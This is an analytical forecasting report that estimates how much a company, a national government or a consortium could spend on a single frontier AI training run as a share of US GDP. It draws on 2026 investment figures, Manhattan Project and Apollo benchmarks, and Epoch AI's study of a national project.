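| | Large company, 2020 | Alphabet, late 2026 | Anthropic, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100 billion | $100 billion | $131 billion |
| Market value | $1 trillion | $3.3 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Borrowing, 10% to 50% of market value | $100–500 billion | $330–1,650 billion | $100–500 billion |
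| Money for the whole project | $200–600 billion | $430–1,750 billion | $231–631 billion |
| Project as a share of US GDP | 1% to 2.9% | 1.3% to 5.3% | 0.7% to 1.9% |
| One run, if the ratio is 10 | $20–60 billion | $43–175 billion | $23–63 billion |
| One run, if the ratio is 2 | $100–300 billion | $215–875 billion | $116–316 billion |

For Alphabet, one run costs between 0.13% and 2.7% of GDP. The top of this range is well above Cotra's 1% ceiling, even though she based it on state projects.

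However, companies have raised money much more slowly than the borrowing rule allows. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). To borrow 10% of its market value, Alphabet alone would have to raise one and a half times that amount. If Alphabet sold a fifth of those bonds ($44 billion) and completes its planned $85 billion stock sale, it will have raised about 4% of its market value. At that pace, reaching 10% would take two to three years, and Alphabet needs the money for its whole business.

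The companies also have less cash to spare than their balance sheets suggest. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by the five companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in that quarter, meaning they invested more than their operations brought in. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the combined free cash flow of these three and Microsoft over the past twelve months fell 70% from a year earlier, to $62 billion.

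Spending too much can also reduce how much a company can borrow. Investors' worries about the cost of AI contributed to Alphabet's 13% drop, and by Cotra's rule, that drop alone reduced what it could borrow by $50 billion to $250 billion. The 10% to 50% range is therefore more plausible as a limit on what a company could raise over several years, with investors' support, than as an amount it could spend in a given year.

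### What companies invest now

Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. The table compares the four largest American investors' capital expenditure plans for 2026 with GDP. The plans are those Fitzgerald lists at the end of October.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | 0.67% |
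| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | 0.59% to 0.62% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | 0.52% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | 0.41% to 0.44% |
| All four | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |

Spending grew during the year. Amazon invested $78.7 billion in the third quarter, a yearly rate of about 0.95% of GDP. In January, the four companies had planned to spend a little over $640 billion in total. Fitzgerald expects them to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, and Bank of America's forecast for the large cloud companies is as high as $1.16 trillion.

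SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has the largest planned increase in investment of any single company. It planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly in its Colossus data centers, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The 2027 plan is about 0.8% of that year's GDP and would require SpaceX to more than triple its investment in one year.

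AI laboratories that rent their hardware spend less. OpenAI's $50 billion for computing in 2026 is 0.15% of GDP and about three times its 2025 spending. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion, or 0.21% of GDP, in the twelve months after September 2026, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its obligations through 2030 total $451.6 billion, an average of $106 billion a year.

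Anthropic cannot easily withdraw from most of these contracts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report on an earlier, smaller total of $518 billion, about 80% of which Anthropic would have to pay whether or not it used the capacity. The commitments are therefore better evidence of future spending than an announced plan would be, provided the company stays solvent. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. That is $67 billion a year, slightly less than it owes for the next twelve months.

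These amounts overlap, because the cloud companies buy much of the hardware that the laboratories rent. A forecaster who adds Anthropic's computing bill to Amazon's investment counts some of the same chips twice. Anthropic will also pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity it has promised.

### How little of the investment reaches one run

Most of the cloud companies' investment pays for capacity to serve customers, not for one training run. Amazon invested $78.7 billion in the third quarter, including $51.1 billion in its cloud business, which rents computers to other companies. According to Epoch AI, Google has said about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. The other half has to support its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its recommendation systems. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta used about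 half of its AI computing power to recommend posts and advertisements.

Only part of the money buys computers. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the rest went to data centers.

Anthropic divides its computing power very differently. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at most another 7% to serving free users. At least 66% paid for training, research and the company's own use of its models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company said that demand exceeded its computing supply, so the low share for customers may partly reflect a shortage. Research spending also covers many experiments and several models.

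In the earlier example, a $100 billion budget produced a training run that would cost about $3 billion at rental prices. With the same proportions, Amazon's $220 billion would produce a run worth about $6.7 billion, or 0.02% of GDP, which is less than a thirtieth of the company's total investment. Dividing Anthropic's $70.7 billion by a project-to-run ratio of 10 gives a similar amount.

The ceiling implied by observed investment is therefore low if companies keep dividing their computing power as they do now, but much higher if a company would interrupt its other work for a model it expected to be transformative. Spending data cannot show whether a company would do that, because none has yet been in a position to build such a model.

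### What a company could expect to earn

In an online discussion of her draft report, Cotra outlined a more detailed way to estimate a company's willingness to spend, but she did not make the estimate. The forecaster would start with the worldwide surplus that a transformative model would create, then estimate how much of it the company that trained the model would keep. The forecaster would also need to project the size of the leading AI company, using either the growth of the world economy or the profits on smaller models, and could then calculate how much a rational company should invest.

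A simple version of the calculation is:

most the project is worth = V × s × p

largest run = most the project is worth ÷ project-to-run ratio

V is the present value of what transformative AI adds to the world economy, after subtracting the cost of running it. A present value counts later income for less than immediate income, because investors have to wait for it. The company keeps a share s of V, and p is the chance that the project succeeds.

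The definition of transformative AI gives a starting point for V. The forecasting tournament defined it by a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous high. If output would otherwise have grown by 3%, AI adds 12% of world output. Epoch AI uses $117 trillion for world output in 2023, so AI would add about $14 trillion a year.

Suppose the company has five years before competitors catch up, and the gain stays at $14 trillion a year. If investors want a 10% annual return, five years of gains are worth about $53 trillion today. The table uses three invented combinations of s and p, with a project-to-run ratio of 10.

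| Case | Share kept | Chance of success | Most the project is worth | Largest run | Run as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1% | 10% | $53 billion | $5.3 billion | 0.02% |
| Moderate | 5% | 20% | $530 billion | $53 billion | 0.16% |
| Optimistic | 10% | 50% | $2.7 trillion | $270 billion | 0.8% |

The highest result is 50 times the lowest, even though V is the same in all three rows. Nobody can measure s or p for a technology that does not exist yet, so this method is better for testing a proposed ceiling than for finding one. For example, a run at 1% of GDP with a ratio of 10 would be part of a project costing $3.3 trillion. With a 20% chance of success, the company would have to keep 31% of the value to break even. With a ratio of 2, the project would cost $660 billion and the company would have to keep about 6%.

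The formula gives the cost at which the company breaks even, but the most profitable budget may be smaller. Each addition to the budget has to raise the chance of success enough to cover its own cost. In the moderate case, success is worth about $2.7 trillion to the company, so doubling the budget from $265 billion to $530 billion makes sense only if it raises the chance of success by at least 10 percentage points.

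Other factors raise the limit. If the project fails, the company still owns chips and data centers that it can use or sell, so it loses less than it spent. It may also have a less capable model that customers will pay for. An established company might also invest to protect its existing business. Google's revenue from search and related services grew 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second. Business Standard attributes the weakness partly to users reading Google's AI summaries instead of its usual results. If a rival's model could take much of that revenue, preventing the loss is part of the return on Google's investment.

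Anthropic's accounts give early evidence of the profits on smaller models. In the first half of 2026, the company had about $10.8 billion, or 66% of its $16.3 billion revenue, left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. This was about 1.8 times the minimum estimate of its computing costs for training, research and internal use. Existing models can therefore finance part of the next one, but at that rate they would provide only $21.5 billion a year, far less than the moderate case requires.

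### Whether companies would spend more or less than is rational

A commenter replied to Cotra that the people who fund transformative AI might not expect a normal return. Part of the wealth Microsoft created now pays for work in poor countries because one of its owners chose to use his fortune that way. Spending on AI might similarly come from a budget for altruism or exploration, and could then exceed what the expected profit would justify.

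Cotra agreed that companies might spend irrationally, but guessed that they were more likely to spend too little than too much. Transformative AI could be more profitable than anything before it, so the rational amount to spend might be more than a company could raise.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports her point about capital. The companies investing the most have started to spend more than their operations bring in, and their shares fell when they reported it. But Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors, "We can fund this plan," and the company expects to invest "meaningfully more" in 2027. Capital has become more expensive for these companies, but the higher cost has not yet stopped them from investing more each year.

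The commenter's point depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's founders will largely control it through a special class of shares, according to thezvi, so they could pursue a project that other shareholders thought too risky. They would still need outside money for anything much larger than the company's $131 billion. Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament suspected that companies were training large models for status, and expected them to become more rational and spend less. Investment has risen steeply since then, which counts against that prediction but doesn't prove the spending was rational.

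Both positions are consistent with a project budget equal to the smaller of what the company's leaders think success is worth and what they can raise. In the optimistic case above, success justifies a $2.7 trillion project, but Alphabet could raise at most $1.75 trillion by Cotra's rule, so financing sets the limit. In the cautious case, the limit is what the project is worth, because Alphabet could raise far more than that.

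### Whether 1% of GDP requires concentrated wealth

Hadshar objected that a company could spend 1% of GDP only if wealth became very concentrated, which she thought might or might not happen. The 2026 figures largely remove this objection for a company's total investment. Amazon's third-quarter spending was close to 1% of GDP at an annual rate, and SpaceX plans to reach about 0.8% in 2027. Alphabet's market value is about 10% of a year's GDP, compared with about 5% for the $1 trillion company that Cotra described in 2020.

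Ownership of the hardware is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A company doesn't have to be rich itself, because it can spend investors' money. Anthropic has raised $141 billion. Only control over investment has to become concentrated, and stock and bond markets can concentrate it faster than a company could save the money from its profits.

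The objection is much stronger if the 1% covers only a single training run, as in Cotra's model. A project that cost 10 times as much as the run would come to $3.3 trillion, as much as Alphabet is worth. Even one that cost only twice as much as the run would come to three times what Amazon plans to invest in 2026.

The supply of chips also limits such a run. At $2.35 an hour, $330 billion rents 16 million H100 chips for a year, which is about the number of H100 equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025. No company could have bought a run of this size then, however wealthy it was, but it becomes more feasible as the supply grows.

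### How far one company can still grow

A company can outgrow the industry only until it uses all of the world's computing power. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the total at the end of 2025, so its share can grow at most 7- to 10-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. Those two, xAI, and the laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

Epoch AI illustrates how quickly this room could disappear. If the two leading companies together have 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. At the same rates, a single company that starts at 12.5% reaches half of the total in just under five years.

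Current plans are consistent with growth near this pace. OpenAI expects its data centers to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts of power capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power will grow faster because newer chips do more per watt. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

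Google could give DeepMind more computing power without buying anything. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, and DeepMind probably uses a little less than half of that. Moving the rest to one project would more than double DeepMind's computing power, but Google would have to turn away cloud customers, who paid it $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and stop running systems that its other products need.

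The share of AI investment available to one company also limits the ceiling in dollars. The world invests close to $1 trillion a year in AI chips and data centers, or about 3% of US GDP. A company with half of that would have a yearly budget of about 1.5% of GDP. If its project-to-run ratio were 10, it could spend 0.15% of GDP on a run, and if the ratio were 2, it could spend 0.75%. To spend much more, the company would need a larger share, or the industry would have to grow relative to the economy.

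### A low, middle and high ceiling

The three methods support a range from about 0.03% to 1% of US GDP for one training run.

| Ceiling | Share of GDP | Amount in 2026 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03% | $10 billion | A yearly computing budget of about $100 billion, and a ratio of 10 |
| Middle | 0.2% | $66 billion | A $660 billion project over several years, and a ratio of 10 |
| High | 1% | $330 billion | The same $660 billion project, and a ratio of 2 |

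The low ceiling fits a company that continues to divide its money among experiments, several models and serving customers. Its budget is close to the average of Anthropic's obligations up to 2030. Even this ceiling is about 20 times the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run, the most expensive run with a published estimate.

The middle ceiling fits a company that believes a transformative model is within reach and persuades investors to pay for it. By Cotra's method, Alphabet could finance the project with its cash and borrowing equal to 17% of its market value. The project would cost somewhat more than the moderate case of the expected-return method justifies, so the company would need a 25% chance of success instead of 20%. As a share of GDP, the cost is also close to the 0.27% that Cotra's company path reaches in 2040.

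The high ceiling requires the same money but puts half of it into the final run. Recent data from AI companies support a ratio near 10, so this is an upper limit, and a forecaster who assumes a company will pay should not use 1% as the central value. The high ceiling happens to equal Cotra's, so a company could in principle pay for a run she justified by comparison with state projects.

Cotra considered basing the ceiling on world output instead of US GDP. She would then have used a lower percentage, because she expected coordination to be weaker worldwide than at the scale of a nation. She kept US GDP because it offered more reference points. The three ceilings are about 0.01%, 0.06% and 0.28% of world output, which is $117 trillion. The middle and high values fall within the range in Epoch AI's interactive model, and the low one is slightly below it.

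A company's ceiling may not stay at a fixed share of GDP. The market value of a leading technology company has roughly doubled relative to the US economy since Cotra wrote her report, and her borrowing rule would have raised the ceiling with it. A forecaster who expects AI companies to keep outgrowing the economy should let the ceiling rise as a percentage of GDP. A fall in technology stocks would lower the ceiling, possibly within days, whereas GDP rarely changes by more than a few percent in a year.

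## How high the ceiling is if a national government pays

If a national government funded AI as heavily as the United States funded Apollo, it could pay for a training run costing about 0.3% of US GDP, or $100 billion. Cotra's ceiling is more than three times as high. She based it on the Manhattan Project and Apollo, but published figures for the two projects range from 0.4% to 3.6% of GDP. Most of the differences come from counting different years or programs, and at least one comes from a mistake.

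### What the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost

The clearest comparison is in a US Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009). It puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946 and that of Apollo at $19.4 billion from 1960 to 1973. Each project cost 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year. The Manhattan Project peaked at 1% of federal spending and Apollo at 2.2%.

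Lohn and Musser cite Stine for their benchmarks but describe the 2.2% as Apollo's yearly share of GDP. Budget data confirm that it is a share of federal spending. The government spent $134.5 billion in 1966, according to *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2010, Historical Tables*, and the $3 billion that Stine gives for Apollo that year is 2.2% of that total. GDP was about $820 billion, judging by Carey's figures, so 2.2% of GDP would have been $18 billion, three times NASA's total spending. Using the correct share lowers Lohn and Musser's benchmark from $450 billion to about $80 billion, which their trend line reaches eight months sooner than the original figure.

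Carey may have made the same mistake. He puts the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 1% of GDP, which equals Stine's figure for its share of federal spending and is 2.5 times her figure for its share of GDP.

Epoch AI gives 0.8% of GDP for the peak of Apollo because it counts all of NASA. The agency's outlays in 1966 were $5.9 billion, which was about 0.7% of GDP and 4.4% of federal spending. CBS News' *Apollo 11* reports the same share of federal spending. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* gives $25.8 billion for Apollo between 1960 and 1973, about half of the $49.4 billion NASA spent in that period. Its Apollo figure is higher than Stine's largely because it includes $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and overhead.

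Cotra's figures are higher because she added several years together. Her 3.6% for Apollo's four peak years, which Hadshar quotes, seems too high, since NASA's total outlays from 1964 to 1967 were $20.6 billion, or 2.5% of GDP in 1966. Her figure is closer to the cost of the entire lunar effort. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society calculates that an effort taking up the same share of the economy in 2020 would have cost $717 billion, about 3.4% of that year's GDP. His total covers 13 years and includes Gemini flights and robotic probes.

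Her 1.7% for the Manhattan Project also looks high. It requires spending to have averaged 0.34% of GDP over five years, close to the 0.4% peak, but President Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb only in December 1942. Tunguz's *Just how much are we spending on AI?* gives 0.9% of GDP in 1945, which seems to be the project's total cost divided by one year's GDP.

| Source | Manhattan Project | Apollo | What the percentages measure |
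|---|---|---|---|
| Stine | 0.4% | 0.4% | Each project's peak year |
| Epoch AI | 0.4% | 0.8% | Peak year, with all of NASA counted as Apollo |
| Carey | 1% | 0.55% | Peak year; the first figure may be a share of federal spending, and the second covers all of NASA |
| Lohn and Musser | Not given | 2.2% | Apollo's peak share of federal spending, labelled as GDP |
| Cotra | 1.7% | 3.6% | Several years added together |
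| Dreier | Not given | 3.4% | The whole lunar effort, 1960 to 1973 |

### Whether the benchmark supports 1% for one run

The megaproject figures cover whole projects, so the table shows them divided by Cotra's ratio of project cost to run cost, which is 2 to 10, to make them comparable with her ceiling for a single run. The last column gives the ratio at which a run would cost exactly 1% of GDP.

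| Project and its cost as a share of one year's GDP | Run, if the ratio is 10 | Run, if the ratio is 2 | Ratio that gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, Cotra's 1.7% | 0.17% | 0.85% | 1.7 |
| Manhattan Project, Tunguz's 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.45% | 0.9 |
| Apollo, Cotra's 3.6% | 0.36% | 1.8% | 3.6 |
| All of NASA from 1964 to 1967, 2.5% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 2.5 |
| The whole lunar effort, 3.4% | 0.34% | 1.7% | 3.4 |

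The Manhattan Project does not support a 1% ceiling. Even with Cotra's figure for the project's cost, a run at that ceiling would take up a larger share of the cost than her range allows. With Tunguz's figure, the run would cost more than the whole project. Apollo supports 1% only if the ratio of project cost to run cost is about 3.5 or lower, whereas recent data from AI companies suggest a ratio near 10.

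The comparison is rough because some of the money bought things that lasted. The Manhattan Project left behind the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and an AI project would still own its chips after the training run. But the cost of a run includes only the time it uses the chips, so their remaining value is not a reason to raise the ceiling.

### When governments spend this much

Stine compared the two projects with federal research on energy technology after the oil crises of the 1970s. Although President Carter called the response to the crisis the "moral equivalent of war", spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of the share that the two projects reached. The research cost more in total than either project, at $118 billion in 2008 dollars, but that spending was spread over 35 years.

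According to Stine, the Manhattan Project and Apollo both responded to a military or political threat, had a single clear goal, and produced technology for the government's own use. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to succeed in the market. An AI project might share the first feature if a government feared that a rival would build transformative AI first. The other two are less certain, because transformative AI is harder to define than a moon landing and companies already sell AI to the public.

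Calling a program a Manhattan Project also doesn't guarantee that it will be funded like one. In 2009 the House of Representatives rejected a "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence" by 256 votes to 172. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China made a Manhattan Project-style program for artificial general intelligence its top recommendation, which shows political interest but doesn't commit any money.

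NASA's Artemis program to return astronauts to the Moon gives an idea of what the United States spends on a goal like Apollo's when it is less urgent. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, projects that Artemis will have spent roughly $105 billion by its first landing, compared with $290 billion for Apollo, both in 2025 dollars. Because the economy has grown so much, Artemis costs only about 0.3% of one year's GDP, less than a tenth of Apollo's share in the 1960s.

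A government's spending ceiling may be far higher than its first budget. The original estimate for the Manhattan Project was $148 million up to 1944, and the final cost was 15 times as much. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the project without knowing what it was.

Megaproject spending also takes years to build up and does not last. NASA's outlays grew from $1.3 billion in 1962 to $5.9 billion in 1966, doubling every 1.8 years. That is close to Cotra's spending path for a company and slower than the recent growth in training costs. By 1970 NASA's outlays had fallen to $3.8 billion, whereas Cotra's ceiling never falls. A forecaster who bases a ceiling on Apollo should give it a starting year and consider that the government may stop paying after several years, especially if early results disappoint.

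### Epoch AI's study of a national project

In July 2025, Arden Berg and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how large a training run a US national project could manage by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government starts the project, combines private companies' AI resources, and invests the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA at its peak. In 2025, those shares equaled $122 billion and $244 billion a year. They did not predict or recommend the project, and they assumed ample political support because they were asking whether chips and electricity would allow such a run.

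Their first estimate multiplies the following factors:

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Yearly investment | $244 billion |
| Share of the money that buys hardware | 0.8 |
| Three years of purchases, with 30% more computing power per dollar each year | 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 |
| Speed per dollar of an H100 | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds |
| Utilisation | 0.4 |
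| Gain from using less precise numbers | 2 |
| Size of the run | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The project would spend $732 billion over three years and use all its chips, equivalent to about 17 million H100s, for one training run. If it spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, the run would be half as large.

Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $45,000 per H100, more than twice the price in the earlier $100 billion example. But that example also assumed lower utilisation and no gain from lower precision, so the differences nearly cancel out. Its assumptions would give 1.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP here.

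For a second estimate, Berg and Ho projected how many AI chips the United States would have anyway. They valued the existing hardware at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's sales and the US share of the world's AI computing power, and allowed for depreciation. They then projected purchases of about $230 billion a year. The existing and new hardware together come to 27 million H100 equivalents, which they calculated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Using the utilisation and precision from the first estimate instead gives about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is close to the study's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is about 500 times the size of the Grok 3 training run.

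Epoch AI concluded that the project would be about two years ahead of the existing trend, but the lead depends on how fast training computation grows. Starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest training run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in August 2029 if computation grew fourfold a year, which would put the project 20 months ahead. If it grew fivefold, the rate Epoch AI now reports, the largest run would reach that size around the end of 2028, and the project would be about one year ahead.

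Combining existing computing power would account for much of this lead. Pooling would give the project four to five times as much computing power as the largest single project, even if it could not speed up the supply of electricity and gave its largest run the same share of its chips as companies do. Epoch AI put the gain at about one year of progress. More recent data support the estimate of four to five times. At the end of 2025, the five largest American owners together had roughly five to seven times as much computing power as OpenAI used.

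The timetable is optimistic because the calculation includes three full years of purchases, but a 100-day run ending by the close of 2027 would need all its chips running by late September. With only the first two years' purchases, the first estimate falls to 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho also noted that developers normally carry out smaller trial runs before such a large increase, which take time. A war over Taiwan could motivate the project but also cut off its supply of chips.

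### How much electricity the run would need

Berg and Ho probably underestimate how much electricity the project would need. They estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would require 7.4 gigawatts, slightly more than the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. They started from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, added 10% for cooling and other equipment, assumed that newer chips need less energy for the same work, and then multiplied by the 0.4 utilisation rate.

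That last step assumes that a chip running at 40% of its theoretical speed uses 40% of its full power. But utilisation here measures how many useful operations a chip completes, not how much electricity it draws. During training, a chip still uses power while it moves data or waits for other chips. Data center builders also have to provide enough power for the highest demand, not the average.

Without the utilisation factor, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts. Dean's forecast of 700 watts per H100 equivalent in 2026 gives almost the same result, 18.9 gigawatts. If chips became another 40% more efficient by 2027, the requirement would still be 13.5 gigawatts.

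Needing 18.5 gigawatts instead of 7.4 changes the study's conclusion about power supply. Epoch AI pointed out that companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027, which is enough for the smaller site but less than half of what the larger one needs. It also considered expanding two planned sites with power from nearby plants. The larger site would need about 10% of Texas's generating capacity if built at Abilene, compared with 2% to 3% for the smaller one, and 29% of Pennsylvania's if built at Homer City, compared with 6%.

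Construction time would be a bigger difficulty than money. At the study's estimate of about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts of power plants, 18.5 gigawatts would cost around $20 billion, a small part of the $732 billion budget. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers', but a very large power plant would still normally take years to build.

If the project were limited to 8.8 gigawatts at one site, it could run about half of the 27 million chips and train a model with roughly 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still more than 200 times Grok 3's training compute. Spreading the run over several sites would ease the power limit but would require coordinating chips over long distances.

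### Public money or control over private chips

In Epoch AI's study, Berg and Ho estimated that NASA's peak share of GDP would come to $244 billion a year, almost the same as the $230 billion they expected American buyers to spend on AI hardware each year without a national project. A government paying that much would therefore only roughly match the private sector's purchases.

Private investment has since grown much faster than GDP. With GDP now at about $33 trillion, the Manhattan Project's peak share would be $132 billion a year and NASA's would be $264 billion. The four largest American investors together plan to spend almost three times NASA's figure in 2026. A government project funded at the Manhattan Project's peak share would spend less than Meta, the smallest of the four, and one funded at NASA's would spend only slightly more than Amazon.

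New public money would also raise chip prices. If the supply of chips were fixed and worldwide spending were $1 trillion a year, an extra $264 billion would get the government about 21% of the new chips and raise prices by 26%. That is a large share for one project, but less than the government could get by combining chips that American companies already own.

A government's power to pool computing may be worth more than its budget, so the amount lawmakers approve is a misleading measure of the ceiling. If a government ordered companies to lend it their chips for 100 days, the official cost of a training run might be low even if the run used $100 billion worth of computation. A forecaster should count the market value of the computation, whoever paid for the hardware.

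Starting later would reduce the advantage further. A government that began buying chips in January 2027 would finish three years of purchases at the end of 2029. With the same budget but better chips, it could do a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's first calculation. If the largest company run kept growing fourfold to fivefold a year, it would reach 3 × 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP by then. To exceed that, the government would need to pool private computing power or spend a larger share of GDP than NASA ever did.

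Public money would matter more if private investment collapsed. A government could keep buying chips after investors had lost interest, and it would face less competition for them. Its money would then sustain spending on compute instead of raising it above what companies were already paying.

### China as the funder

At market exchange rates, China's GDP is about $20 trillion, roughly three-fifths of US GDP. If China spent the same share of its GDP as the US spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak, it would spend $80 billion a year. Matching NASA's peak share would take $160 billion a year, and a training run at 1% of China's GDP would cost $200 billion.

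Exchange rates are a reasonable way to value spending on imported chips, but they understate what China can buy at home, where construction, electricity and salaries cost less. China's economy is already larger than the United States' by purchasing power, so a forecaster who uses that measure to define frontier GDP would have to base the ceiling on China.

China's supply of chips limits the size of a run more than its GDP does. Dean forecast a 12% share for a Chinese national effort. Applied to the 16 million H100 equivalents operating worldwide at the end of 2025, that share would be 1.9 million. Using all of them for 120 days at 30% utilisation would give 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At the American rental price of $2.35 an hour, this run would cost $13 billion, or less than 0.07% of China's GDP.

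A ceiling of 1% of Chinese GDP would therefore have no effect until China had far more chips. US export controls restrict its imports of the most advanced chips, and building factories to make substitutes takes years even with generous funding. For the same reason, pooling matters more to China. If it put its 12% of the world's computing power into one project, that project would have about as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The five largest American owners together had six times as much.

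China could still affect the American ceiling. Both megaprojects in Stine's comparison began in response to a rival, so a large Chinese project would make an American one more likely. A forecaster who assigns each government a separate probability of paying should not treat their decisions as independent.

### A low, middle and high ceiling

These ceilings are for the United States and assume that its government has decided to fund a project.

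| Ceiling | Share of US GDP | Amount in 2026 | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.03% | $10 billion | A project that costs as much as Artemis, and a ratio of 10 |
| Middle | 0.3% | $100 billion | Three years of investment at NASA's peak share of GDP, with all the chips in one 100-day run |
| High | 1.7% | $560 billion | A project as large as the whole lunar effort, and a ratio of 2 |

The low ceiling applies to a government that wants a national AI project but sees no urgent threat. It is about the same as the low ceiling for a company, so a government would not necessarily pay more than a company.

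Two separate calculations support the middle ceiling. Renting the 17 million H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's first estimate for 100 days would cost about $97 billion at $2.35 an hour, or 0.3% of GDP. The whole project would cost 7.6 times as much as the run, which is within Cotra's range. Dividing the lunar effort's 3.4% of GDP by a project-to-run cost ratio of 10 gives almost the same ceiling. Using the Manhattan Project's peak share instead would lower the ceiling to about 0.15%.

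To reach Cotra's 1%, the project would have to run all 17 million chips on one model for most of a year. It would have none left for experiments and would have to accept the risk of a single very long run. A government could do this in an emergency, but it is a poor central assumption.

The high ceiling is enough to rent 27 million H100s for a year, as many as Epoch AI expected the whole United States to have by the end of 2027. A government could pay even more in a major war; the Second World War took 37.8% of US GDP in 1944, by Tunguz's figures. But chips and electricity would limit the training run long before the government's ability to pay did.

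The government's middle ceiling is only about 1.5 times the company's 0.2%, and its high ceiling is 1.7 times the company's 1%. The gap was tenfold in Carey's 2018 analysis, but companies have since raised their spending to the level of a megaproject. A forecast that includes both funders uses the higher ceiling in each year, and includes the government's ceiling only from the year the government decides to pay.

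## How high the ceiling is if a consortium pays

A consortium raises the spending ceiling only if its members gain more from combining their money than they lose through poor coordination. A plausible middle estimate is that a consortium could spend about 0.3% of US GDP, or $100 billion, on a training run, which is no more than the US government could pay alone. No consortium has trained one of the world's leading models, so the evidence for this figure is weaker than the evidence for a company's or a government's ceiling.

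### Three kinds of consortium

The ceiling is a percentage of a base amount, which depends on who the consortium's members are. If companies pool their budgets, the base is the money they can raise together. If allied governments each contribute a share of GDP, it is their combined GDP. If companies join a state, it is the public money plus whatever the companies agree to add.

The ceiling for any of these groups is:

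largest run = base × yearly fraction × years ÷ project-to-run ratio × (1 − discount)

The coordination discount is the part of the members' potential contribution that does not reach the shared training run. Members may hold money back, spend it on their own projects, or have chips that cannot work together.

Cotra's 1% ceiling fits this formula with a discount of zero. The AI researcher Rohin Shah explained its derivation in the discussion under Cotra's 2020 draft. Past megaprojects suggest that a government could spend about 0.75% of GDP a year for four years. Transformative AI would be worth more, so Cotra raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's GDP in total. Dividing by a project-to-run ratio of 5 gives 1% for the run. The passage that Hadshar quotes leaves out this division. At a ratio of 10, which recent company data support, the same project would pay for a run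 of only 0.5% of GDP.

### National or world output

In the same discussion, the commenter Vaniver questioned using one country's GDP. He expected the spending to come from multinational companies, which depend more on the world economy than on any one country's. He thought a world base would raise the ceiling by at most two to three doublings, or four to six years if spending doubles every two years. Spending would reach the ceiling that much later, but the forecast arrival date could change by a different amount.

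Vaniver also considered a divided world in which Alphabet operates everywhere except China, where Baidu dominates. He still expected roughly a fourfold increase, but was less sure what fraction of total output would go to AI. A company has no army or welfare system to pay for, so it could put more of its resources into AI, but it has far fewer resources than a whole economy. He guessed that these differences would cancel out, leaving the fraction at about 1%.

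Cotra replied that she would have paired world output with a lower percentage, because coordination would be weaker than within something the size of a nation, "even if it's not actually a literal nation". She also said that GDP had more reference points, but she felt quite uncertain about the choice.

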